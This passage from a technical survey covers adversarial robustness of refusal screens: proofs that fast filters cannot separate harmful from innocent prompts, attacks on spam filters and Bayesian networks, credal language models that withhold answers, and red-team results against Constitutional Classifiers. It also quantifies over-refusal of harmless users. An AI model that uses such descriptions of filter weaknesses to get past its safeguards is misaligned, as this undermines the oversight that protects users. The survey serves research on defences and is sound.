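All these bounds concern how much a learner can find out and ignore computation time. The time needed to compute the weighted potential typically grows exponentially with d. Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule even when no rule fits the data perfectly, and such a procedure can be very slow. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Patel, Klivans and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting individual inputs and rejecting a whole batch are computationally equivalent. Both are intractable even for linear rules without assumptions about the clean distribution.

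In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under a cryptographic assumption that, for some language models, no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. Such a filter must refuse harmful and innocent prompts at nearly the same rate. This is compatible with the learning guarantees, because no rule that a fast filter can compute is always right for these models.

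Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but note that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The theorem shows that such models exist, but doesn't give a failure rate for filters on the models people use. It also doesn't apply to a filter that runs for as long as the model itself. A developer could therefore avoid this limit by using a much slower filter, but would then have to make sure that a system as powerful as the model judges requests well.

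### Learning with credal sets as hypotheses

A different line of work requires only that some hypothesis correctly limits what the adversary can do, rather than that some rule is always right. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the outcome only of the arm it chose. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a version, now called robust bandits, in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. One hypothesis, h*, is true. Each time the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution P from the set h*(x), and the outcome is drawn at random from P.

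The benchmark is the best reward that someone who knew h* could guarantee:

V* = max over arms x of (min over P in h*(x) of the expected reward).

The learner's regret is T × V* minus its expected total reward. This is the Gamma-minimax rule applied to a credal set that the learner has to discover. In the running example, the arms could be refusal rates for suspicious requests, and V* would be the equilibrium loss of 0.044. A learner with that loss would have zero regret, even if attackers kept using suspicious wording and the learner could have lost less by refusing more often.

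The weaker assumption helps with the problem Nachbar identified, which is that a learner's best strategy may lie outside the set its opponent is prepared to predict. A hypothesis that only limits the opponent's behaviour can be true even when the learner could not describe the opponent's strategy.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a case where a polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The sets of arms and outcomes are both balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The learner keeps a rough guess of which average outcomes are possible and plays an arm with the best worst-case reward under that guess. When the observed average is far enough from the guess, the learner enlarges the guess to include it and chooses again.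 It needs only about ln T revisions, and it never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape when outcomes fall into categories such as "harmful and answered". Even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is then hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which that step is easy but learning is still hard.

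A standard bandit algorithm runs quickly on a short list of policies, but its guarantee is weak when serious losses are rare. For ten refusal rates, the regret bound is of order √(10T) times the range of possible losses on one request, which is 100 in the running example. Over a million requests, the bound is about 0.3 per request, three times the largest possible average loss from answering everything.

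## Experiments on Bayesian classifiers under attack

Researchers have measured how much harm actual attacks do to classifiers that act on a single posterior, including spam filters and neural networks. Worst-case theorems do not show this. Of these systems, spam filters are the closest to a screen for requests, because a spammer can reword a message much as an attacker rewords a request.

### A one-word attack on a spam filter

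*Adversarial classification* reports tests on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier whose only input is which of 54 words an email contains. It treats the words as independent within spam and within legitimate mail, so it multiplies one likelihood ratio per word. The experimenters trained it on three quarters of the emails, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

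The simulated attacker could add at most one word to each spam message and did not change legitimate mail. He gained 5 units if a spam message got through and lost 5 if the filter caught it, and adding a word reduced his payoff by half a unit. He also knew how likely the filter was to flag each version of a message.

| Filter | Test emails | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
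| Naive Bayes | Clean | 88.6% | 19% | about 6.8% |
| Naive Bayes | Attacked | 76.1% | 50% | about 6.8% |
| Attacker-aware | Attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% | 1.9% |

The figure of 6.8% for legitimate mail flagged as spam corrects what is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point. *Adversarial classification* gives 68% for naive Bayes under attack, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* repeats that number for both clean and attacked mail. A filter that flagged 68% of legitimate mail and missed 19% of spam would be right only about 51% of the time on this collection. The other figures imply a rate between 6% and 7%, and the same filter flagged 6.6% of legitimate mail in a later test.

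The attacker-aware filter starts from the same naive Bayes estimates but allows for the possibility that a spammer has altered the message. It considers the message as received and every version with one word removed, and calculates

P(received | spam) = Σ P(original | spam) × P(spammer turns original into received),

summed over the possible originals. Adversarial risk analysis supplies the last factor by simulating the spammer's decision.

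Surprisingly, this filter does better on attacked mail than naive Bayes does on clean mail. One explanation in *Adversarial classification* is that allowing for an adversary keeps a model from overfitting its training data. Another is that adding a word is so easy for the spammer that he almost always does it. An email that looks like unaltered spam is then probably legitimate, so the filter lets it through and flags fewer legitimate emails.

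The reported results for the attacker-aware filter all come from attacked mail, and the second explanation suggests that a spammer who stopped adding words might get more past the filter. Attackers in the running example have the same opportunity when the screener stops refusing suspicious requests.

As a rough illustration, suppose these error rates carried over to the running example, with a loss of 100 for every malicious request answered. The average loss per request would be about 0.118 for naive Bayes under attack and 0.037 for the attacker-aware filter, compared with 0.100 for answering everything. However, spam makes up 39% of the emails, while malicious requests make up 0.1% of the example's traffic, so a filter built for the example would use a different threshold and make different errors.

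The experimenters also let the attacker add two words, and included two other collections of email:

| Collection | Naive Bayes: accuracy | Naive Bayes: spam missed | Attacker-aware: accuracy | Attacker-aware: spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 60.1% | 90.4% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 100% | 82.4% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 100% | 95.8% | 5.7% |

To save time, the attacker-aware filter in this test sampled only half as many originals as there were possibilities. Under the one-word attack, a sample a tenth the size of the full list of possible originals reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 84.1% and raised missed spam to 37%. The list grows quickly with the number of words the attacker may change, and a free-text request has far too many possible originals to list.

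### When the filter is wrong about its attacker

Game-theoretic filters usually assume that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs. *Adversarial classification* compared such a filter with the attacker-aware one when this assumption was false. The game-theoretic filter assumed one exact value for the attacker's estimate of the probability that the filter would flag a given message, while the attacker-aware filter put a probability distribution around the same value. The experimenters then drew the attacker's real estimates at random around that value, varying the amount of scatter.

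With little scatter, the two filters did about equally well, except that the attacker-aware filter was less accurate when it allowed for too much uncertainty. With a lot of scatter, the game-theoretic filter did worse, while the attacker-aware filter stayed above 89% accuracy in every combination tested. Its accuracy stayed above 87% in a second version, where the random errors did not follow the type of distribution that the filter assumed.

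These mistakes are mild, because the real estimates still clustered around the assumed value, and the filter's assumptions about the attacker's payoffs and the number of words he could add were correct. A spammer who added five words when the filter allowed for only one would be a harder test. The experiment supports using a distribution instead of a single guess about the attacker, but it does not show what happens when the distribution excludes the real attacker.

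The weakness is not limited to naive Bayes. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, attacked a regression model that uses 76 yes-or-no features to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and benign software. Its accuracy fell from 69% to 53% when the attacker could change one feature, and to 42% when he could change four. They also extended the attacker-aware method to models of this kind, which predict the label directly instead of modelling how each class produces its features.

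### Why Bayesian neural networks might resist attack

Training gives an ordinary neural network a single value for each of its weights. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over the weights, and it averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that distribution. If those networks disagree about an input, the averaged prediction is uncertain, and a system could abstain. Researchers hoped that attacked inputs would cause such disagreement.

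Many attacks use the gradient of the loss, which indicates the small change to an input that increases the network's error fastest. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that in an idealised limit this gradient vanishes for a Bayesian network. The argument has three steps:

1. Realistic inputs, such as images of digits, occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. A network that makes no errors anywhere on the surface has no gradient along it, so harmful changes must lead away from the surface.
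2. For any such network, another set of weights fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient away from the surface.
3. Averaging over the posterior cancels these opposite gradients, even though each network in the average is vulnerable on its own.

The proof requires infinitely wide networks, unlimited data, a perfect fit and a flat surface. Even then, it shows only that the gradient is zero, so an attacker has no direction to follow, but harmful inputs may still exist some distance away.

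Bortolussi and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a small synthetic dataset. The gradients shrank as the number of averaged networks grew. The Bayesian networks also resisted attacks, including those that do not use gradients, better than ordinary networks did.

These experiments have to approximate the posterior, because nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples that approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Researchers treat it as the gold standard, but it is practical only for small networks. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and is faster.

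### The results of "Attacking Bayes"

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the public code behind several claims of robustness and found errors in all of it. Correcting the code for the experiments by Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues reversed the result. The table gives accuracy on attacked MNIST digits.

| Method of approximating the posterior | Originally reported | After correction |
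|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.8% | 0.07% |

In every study that Feng and colleagues examined, the code converted the network's outputs into probabilities twice, which made the probabilities more even and weakened the attack. In the experiments in the table, the code also averaged the gradients of the separate networks when it should have taken the gradient of their averaged prediction, and numerical overflow set many gradients to zero. The networks looked robust because the attacks were faulty. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem about the infinite limit.

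They found different faults in a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, who had used a network's uncertainty to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. A coding error had made the noisy comparison images almost identical. The code had also let the network use statistics of each test batch, which could reveal the group an image came from. With these errors fixed, detection was no better than chance.

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests. Their attacker knew the whole model, could sample from its posterior, and could change each pixel's value, which ranged from 0 to 1, by a limited amount. Each dataset, including CIFAR-10 (a set of small images), has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

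| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Bayesian, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Bayesian, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Bayesian, variational inference | 93.5% | 5.2% |
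| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 4.7% |

Smaller changes did less damage, but the Bayesian networks had no clear advantage there either.

A network that mislabels attacked images could still be safe if it abstained on them. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected those with the most uncertain predictions. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the network mislabels every attacked image and no clean one, random rejection scores 50%, the worst possible detector about 15% and the best about 85%. (Feng and colleagues give 12.5% and 87.5% as the limits, which treats the accuracy curve as a straight line.)

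Under an attack on both the label and the uncertainty, the faster approximations scored between 17% and 29% across the three datasets, so they mostly rejected the clean images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 41% on Fashion-MNIST and 60% on MNIST. The 60% is better than random, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept some ability to detect attacks on digits, although Feng and colleagues count all of these results as failures.

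The last task was to recognise inputs of the wrong kind, such as pictures of clothing shown to a network trained on digits. Bayesian neural networks are normally good at this. The attacker altered only the pictures of clothing, to make the network more certain about them. The score for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell from 84% to 47%, and the other methods fell to between 15% and 20%. If a safety screen failed in this way, attackers would get answers while honest users were refused.

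The evidence from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is weaker than the rest. The network had only about 100,000 weights. The appendix describes a run that kept 100 samples after training on 10,000 images, and a run that short may not have come close to the exact posterior. The appendix also gives a clean accuracy of about 96%, which does not match the 99.3% in the main results.

### Results from 2025

Even an exact posterior does not prevent attacks, because a model can correctly estimate how the output depends on the original inputs and still be given altered ones. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) developed attacks on both the predictions and the stated uncertainty of Bayesian models. Their simplest case is a linear regression with two inputs, whose posterior has an exact formula. The true coefficients are −1 and 2, and the model has enough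 data to estimate them well. Moving the inputs by a distance of 1 can therefore shift the prediction by about 2.2 (the square root of 5), more than twice the standard deviation of the noise.

In a second paper, the same researchers added the attacker to the model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained Bayesian networks as if each label depended on an altered version of the image:

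P(label | image, weights) = Σ P(label | altered image, weights) × P(altered image | image, weights),

summed over the possible alterations. The last factor represents uncertainty about the attacker. The result is still a single posterior over the weights, which they approximated by variational inference.

The table gives results on MNIST for a 50-step attack that limits the total distance between the original and altered images to 2.

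| Attacks used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| One-step attacks, without random noise | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attacks, with random noise | 96% | 67% |
| Mixture of several kinds of attack | 97% | 70% |
| Attacks generated by a second network | 96% | 60% |

The first row agrees with "Attacking Bayes", although the attack limit differs. Both networks in the one-step attack rows were trained on a mix of clean and attacked images, so those rows show the value of accounting for uncertainty about the attacker. The best-performing network had an advantage because its training mix included the kind of attack used in the test.

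Mixing clean images into the training data also matters. A network trained only on attacks generated by a second network classified just 59% of clean images correctly. A similar loss of accuracy on clean inputs would make a screen produce many more false refusals.

The best-defended network also gave poor probabilities under attack, which its accuracy doesn't show. The average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true digit was 2.88. Giving every digit a probability of 10% would have scored better, at 2.30. The network was right 70% of the time, but it scored worse than equal probabilities would have because it was so confident in some of its mistakes. A screen that compared such probabilities with a Bayes threshold could make serious errors.

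The second paper also tested a method that leaves training unchanged and infers what the original image was, as the attacker-aware spam filter does with words. It achieved 81% accuracy under attack but only 89% on clean images, and it needs the training data at test time.

Certified methods are meant to replace such tests with proofs that bound the harm from any change within a stated limit. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) reviews earlier work that certified Bayesian neural networks or trained them to be easier to certify. According to Feng and colleagues, robustness certificates generally cover much smaller changes than the attacks in their tests. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses a posterior that accounts for the attacker, and proves bounds on the model's loss on new data. In the paper's experiments,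 this posterior consistently resisted attacks better than the ordinary one, but the results mainly concern linear regression, which is far simpler than a model that reads requests.

### What caused the failures

The best-supported explanation is that the models did not include the attacker. The two spam filters used the same estimates of word frequencies, and each used a single probability distribution. Adding a model of the spammer reduced missed spam from 50% to 17.7%. The neural networks in the 2025 comparison also used the same inference method and differed mainly in the attacks they had been trained on.

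Approximate inference cannot fully explain the vulnerability, because the linear regression had an exact posterior and was still vulnerable. It may partly explain the failure to detect attacks, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo detected them much better than the faster methods did. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was no better than those methods at labelling attacked images.

None of these experiments tests whether using a single prior was the problem. Such a test would run the same attacks on two versions of the same classifier, one with a single distribution over attackers and the other with a set of distributions. The successful defences all used a single distribution, so using one does not guarantee failure. But most of them were tested against attackers similar to those they modelled. The network trained on attacks generated by a second network had a harder test, because its training had not included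 the type of attack used against it. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the network trained on that type.

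## Experiments on methods that use sets of distributions

Researchers have also built classifiers, language models and learning agents that act on a set of distributions, and some have compared them with single-distribution versions built from the same parts. Most of these tests involve accidental changes to the data, such as a blurred image or a wrong document, and very few involve an opponent who knows the decision rule.

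### How much contamination a prediction survives

In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) used Huber's contamination sets to flag unreliable predictions. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, a type used in spam filters, and surrounded each learned distribution with a contamination set. They then raised the contamination level until some distribution in the set gave a different label, and treated predictions that changed at a low level as fragile.

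The system rejects the most fragile predictions first. The baseline rejects the predictions with the highest entropy, whose posterior is spread most evenly over the labels. The score is the accuracy on the remaining cases, averaged over all rejection rates. One version of the method contaminates the whole distribution at once, and the other contaminates each part of the naive Bayes model separately. Entropy did better than the first version on 11 of 14 tasks and better than the second on eight. On one set of heart scans, the first version scored 57%, compared with 95% for entropy.

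Detavernier and De Bock got better results by combining the two rankings, averaging each case's positions with weights tuned on the training data. The combination of entropy and the first version beat both of them on eight tasks, though never by more than about 1.4 percentage points. The test data came from the same source as the training data, and nobody attacked the classifier. In earlier work with artificial data, they found that fragility was the better warning sign when data were scarce or the distribution had shifted.

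### Language models that withhold an answer

A similar test for language models treats disagreement between several versions of a model as the warning sign. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned three small open models by training five adapters for each model and dataset. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that leave the original weights unchanged. The five differed in size, learning rate, the parts of the model they were applied to and the sample of training data. Each gives its own probabilities for the possible answers, and the credal set consists of all mixtures of these five distributions.

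The system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives it is above the highest probability any adapter gives to each alternative. Otherwise, it returns every answer that this rule, called interval dominance, has not excluded. Interval dominance is stricter than maximality. For free-form questions, the system first groups answers that mean the same thing. It also adds the probability of answers it did not generate to every upper limit, which makes it more cautious.

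In the main test, the system answered questions about a passage, and the experimenters then replaced or altered the passage.

| Model | Questions answered, intact passage | Accuracy on those | Accuracy if forced to answer all | Questions answered, corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 95% | 75% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.6% | 96% | 78% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 91% | 74% | 7.6% |

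The system almost never answered when the passage was corrupted, but it also withheld more than half of its answers when the passage was accurate. Between 22% and 33% of the few answers it gave about corrupted passages were correct.

The most informative baseline averages the predictions of the same five adapters and answers when the entropy of the average is below a threshold. Manchingal and colleagues tuned that threshold so that the baseline and the credal rule answered the same share of questions about intact passages. When the passages were corrupted, the tuned baseline answered more questions than the credal rule on Llama and Gemma, but not on Qwen. The difference on Gemma was about ten questions out of 250. In six multiple-choice comparisons without corruption, the credal rule was more accurate than the tuned baseline in four, equally accurate in one and slightly less accurate in one.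 Its largest advantage was 1.7 percentage points.

In practice, the rule behaves like a fixed threshold of one half on the lowest probability any adapter gives the answer, although Manchingal and colleagues present it as having no threshold to tune. If every adapter gives an answer a probability above one half, no alternative can reach one half under any adapter, so the answer dominates. The rule and the threshold disagreed on only nine of 2,250 prompts.

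A threshold of one half suits a system for which a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. If accepting a harmful input loses 100 and rejecting a harmless one loses 1, a screener should accept an input only when the lower probability that it is harmless is at least about 99%. Manchingal and colleagues tested penalties only up to four to one, and at that penalty the models answered only 14% to 18% of questions about intact passages, all correctly.

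Differences in capitalization can also make the system withhold answers. On a second set of questions with passages, one adapter wrote its answers in lower case while the others used capitals. The system answered only 1% to 6% of these questions, although its best guesses were right 76% to 86% of the time. It also took 12 to 24 seconds per prompt on the first dataset, compared with two or three seconds for a common method that samples one model repeatedly.

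The most important result for refusals comes from a test on 250 harmful prompts and 250 ordinary instructions. On Gemma, the adapters agreed on a response to 97% of the harmful prompts and 38% of the harmless ones. They agreed on the harmful prompts because safety training had taught them all to refuse. Disagreement between adapters therefore measures uncertainty about what to say, not the probability that a request is malicious. A screener who refused whenever the adapters disagreed would turn away most of the harmless users in this test.

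A credal set is useful only if it is wide enough to include the true distribution. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) notes that researchers usually judge such sets indirectly, for example by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. It proposes a statistical test of whether the sets contain the true distribution. Manchingal and colleagues ran a simpler check on multiple-choice questions. They grouped answers with similar intervals and compared each group's average interval with its accuracy. The accuracy fell inside the interval in 24 of 30 groups. In the other six it was below the lower limit, so the adapters were overconfident.

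Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) had earlier built the imprecision into the model's output in *Random-Set Large Language Models*. Their model assigns belief to groups of tokens (pieces of text) as well as to single tokens, so it doesn't need a collection of adapters.

### Avoiding rare but severe losses

A set can also widen when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build one for each input from the training examples that most resemble it. Similar examples count as evidence, weighted by their closeness in the network's internal representation. If p̂ is the local estimate and e the total evidence, the set contains every distribution p with

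KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α) / e,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α is a plausibility level that the user chooses. Familiar inputs get small sets and strange ones get large sets.

The choice of α could greatly affect how many requests a screen refuses. If a screen has seen e closely similar requests and all were harmless, the upper probability of harm is 1 − α^(1/e). Consider a Gamma-minimax screener with a loss of 100 for allowing a harmful request and 1 for refusing a harmless one. At α = 0.95, the level used in most of the paper's image experiments, it would refuse until it had seen about five such requests. At α = 0.15, the level in one of the paper's other experiments, it would need about 190. The added refusals would mostly affect honest users with a new kind of request.

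Löhr and colleagues then apply a version of Gamma-minimax that counts only the part of a loss above a cut-off, to reduce conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst losses (for example, the worst 5%). The baselines included two networks trained directly to reduce that average. This training is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, because the average of the worst 5% equals the highest expected loss over all reweightings of the data that multiply no case's weight by more than 20. These networks therefore already guard against one set of distributions, and the new method adds a second set for the learner's uncertainty about each input.

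In tests on corrupted images of tissue, where none of the systems could abstain, the credal method's worst losses were no larger than the baselines' at any level of corruption. Its average loss was lower than theirs under heavy corruption and slightly higher under light corruption.

A simulated driving task shows the drawback more clearly. A short route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, while a long detour is safe. The agents plan from a fixed record of past visits to each square.

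- An agent that maximises expected reward under its best estimates crashed in about 27% of drives.
- An agent that considers its worst losses, but trusts those estimates, also took the short route when the record contained too few visits to the hazards. If it had seen no crash, it estimated the risk as zero.
- An agent with the same aim and a credal set never crashed. After one uneventful visit, its set still allowed a crash probability of up to 85%, and after eight visits, up to 21%.

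The last two agents differ only in the credal set, so the difference in their results comes from the set. The detour earns a reward of 14, compared with an expected 20.4 for the short route. This caution also requires a lot of data about the safe option. Even after 1,000 uneventful visits to each safe square, the worst-case chance of a crash on the detour was 4.6%.

In these experiments, nobody changed the images or the road in response to the method. The set of distributions widens when an input looks unfamiliar, which helps with accidental corruption, but an attacker would try to keep the set narrow by making a harmful input look familiar.

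### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that cannot describe their environment completely, perhaps because it contains opponents as complex as themselves. Vanessa Kosoy, who also introduced robust bandits, developed it from 2020 with a collaborator who writes as Diffractor. A hypothesis may be a set of distributions instead of one. The agent averages over the uncertainties it can weight, takes the worst case over the rest, and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed value. Unlike an agent that only updates every distribution in a credal set, an infra-Bayesian agent also keeps a record of what its policy would have earned in the possibilities that an observation rules out.

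That record prevents the time inconsistency in the earlier marker example, in which 0.8% of requests are malicious and markers A and B are equally common. Let t be the unknown share of attackers with marker A. If a screener planned to answer everyone and then sees an A, she counts a loss of 0.80t for answering, plus the 0.80(1 − t) she would have lost on B. The total is 0.80 whatever t is. For refusing, she counts a loss of up to 1.30, made up of 0.50 on A and 0.80 on B. She therefore answers as planned, whereas ordinary updating followed by Gamma-minimax would have made her refuse.

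Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, which handles simple repeated choices. In their main experiment, an agent chooses between two options that pay 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also occasionally loses 1,000. The Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to safe and risky worlds and plans for the worse of the two. Regret is how much less an agent earns than it would with the best policy for the world it is in.

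| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times that of the Bayesian with a correct prior. The regrets imply that the experiment ran for 100 rounds and that each pull of the trapped option had a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the agent knew which option paid more often, that option would be the wrong choice only if the probability of a risky world were above 4%. With 1% of worlds risky, always choosing it would lose about 0.10 per round on average, including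 catastrophes, while always avoiding it would lose about 0.40.

The comparison also leaves out a cautious Bayesian. Any prior well above 4% would favour the safer option, so the experiment does not show that the agent needed a set of distributions. A second experiment has a similar limitation. The agents knew only that one option gave a reward between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option and would never switch, no matter how often the first did better. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have led to the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent made.

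Only the third experiment includes an opponent who reads the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. Taking only the closed box is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent found the better policy at every accuracy tested. But the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and faced no uncertainty that lacked probabilities. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, including the predictor's response to each. Adversarial risk analysis also makes this comparison, using a single prior.

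### Direct attacks on networks that output sets

*Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023) reports the largest gain under attack. Its network assigns weight to groups of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes. The weight on "cat" alone is the lower probability of a cat, and the total weight on all groups that include cats is the upper probability. To choose a label, the network divides each group's weight equally among its members, which gives a single distribution, and picks the class with the highest total. The set of distributions therefore affects the decision only through training.

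The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step attack that follows the gradient of the network's loss.

| Largest change per pixel | Random-set | Ordinary | Bayesian | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| 0.005 | 60.2% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 34.0% |
| 0.02 | 60.0% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 60.0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

The random-set network seems far more robust, with no loss of clean accuracy. However, its accuracy under attack hardly changes as the attacker's limit grows tenfold, which is suspicious because larger changes to an image should do more damage. *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* explains that for many images the network's loss and its gradient are exactly zero, so the attack leaves those images unchanged. Feng and colleagues found that vanishing gradients had made Bayesian networks look robust when they were not. The attacker in this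 experiment knew the network but did not adapt when the gradient vanished, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who would adapt.

In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) repeats these tests and describes credal interval networks, which give a lower and an upper probability for each class. I know of no direct attack on an interval network.

The random-set network can also return a set of labels by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose a cut-off so that the set contains the true label with a stated frequency. With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 95%, the sets met the target on average for unaltered images. The guarantee requires new inputs to resemble the held-out ones, and an attacker can break that condition. Robust versions of the method widen the sets to allow for every change within a stated limit, so a system that abstains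 unless one label remains would abstain more often.

*Trust but Verify* (2020), an older experiment, tested abstention under attack, though without credal sets. It scores each label by how much a change to the input would improve the model's fit and how large that change would have to be. Under a small gradient-based attack, a filter based on the network's ordinary confidence had to reject more than 70% of images to match the new score's accuracy with no rejections. Confidence is therefore a poor basis for abstention once someone has altered the input, and any credal method should also be compared with stronger baselines.

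### Credal rules and tuned thresholds

No study found so far compares a credal refusal rule with a well-tuned single threshold against an attacker who adapts to the rule. The test by Manchingal and colleagues comes closest, because both systems used the same adapters and answered the same share of clean questions. But the corrupted passages were not chosen to defeat either system.

For a screen that can only answer or refuse, gamma-minimax differs little in practice from a conventional approach. Gamma-minimax roughly compares the upper probability of harm with a threshold, while a conventional screen compares the average. On fixed traffic, a tuned conventional screen may do just as well. The upper probability could help when an attack raises the probability of harm under some distributions in the set but the average stays low.

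An attacker who knows the rule would look for harmful requests that every member of the set considers harmless. Manchingal and colleagues warn that five adapters on one model can share the same mistakes, and that no rule based on their disagreement can detect a mistake they all make. Random corruption rarely produces such shared mistakes, so success against it does not show how often a determined attacker could find them. A fair test would set both screens to the same rate of false refusals, let the attacker study each one, and allow the same number of attempts against each.

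## Evidence from deployed refusal systems

Companies that operate refusal systems report how much live traffic a screen refuses, how much computation it adds, and how often red teams (people the company asks to attack the screen) get past it. These reports do not state priors or losses, so any decision rule attributed to the companies is an interpretation. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic's reports on its own products.

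### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen made of two classifiers. One reads the user's request, the other reads the model's reply as it appears, and either can stop the exchange. A language model generated much of the training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. This list is the "constitution" of the title, a different document from the one that guides Claude's behaviour.

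The paper's main results come from different versions of the system. Red-teamers spent an estimated 4,700 hours attacking a prototype, and none of their submitted reports showed it answering all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, with rules about chemical weapons only, increased computation by 23.7% and, in 5,000 sampled conversations, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is only 19 conversations, so sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The later version stopped 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, but the human red-teamers never attacked it. The paper therefore does not show that one system both withstood determined people and refused few harmless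 requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with two stages. A linear probe first computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, which takes almost no extra computation. If the result is high enough, a separate classifier examines the request and reply together, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores is too high. Because the probe uses the model's own computation, the limits that Ball and colleagues proved for fast filters may not apply to it.

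The team ran the system on a month of live traffic. Of every million requests, about 55,000 went to the second stage and about 500 would have been refused. The first stage can use a very low threshold for flagging requests because a second check does almost no harm to an honest user.

The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtains answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

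| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per thousand red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
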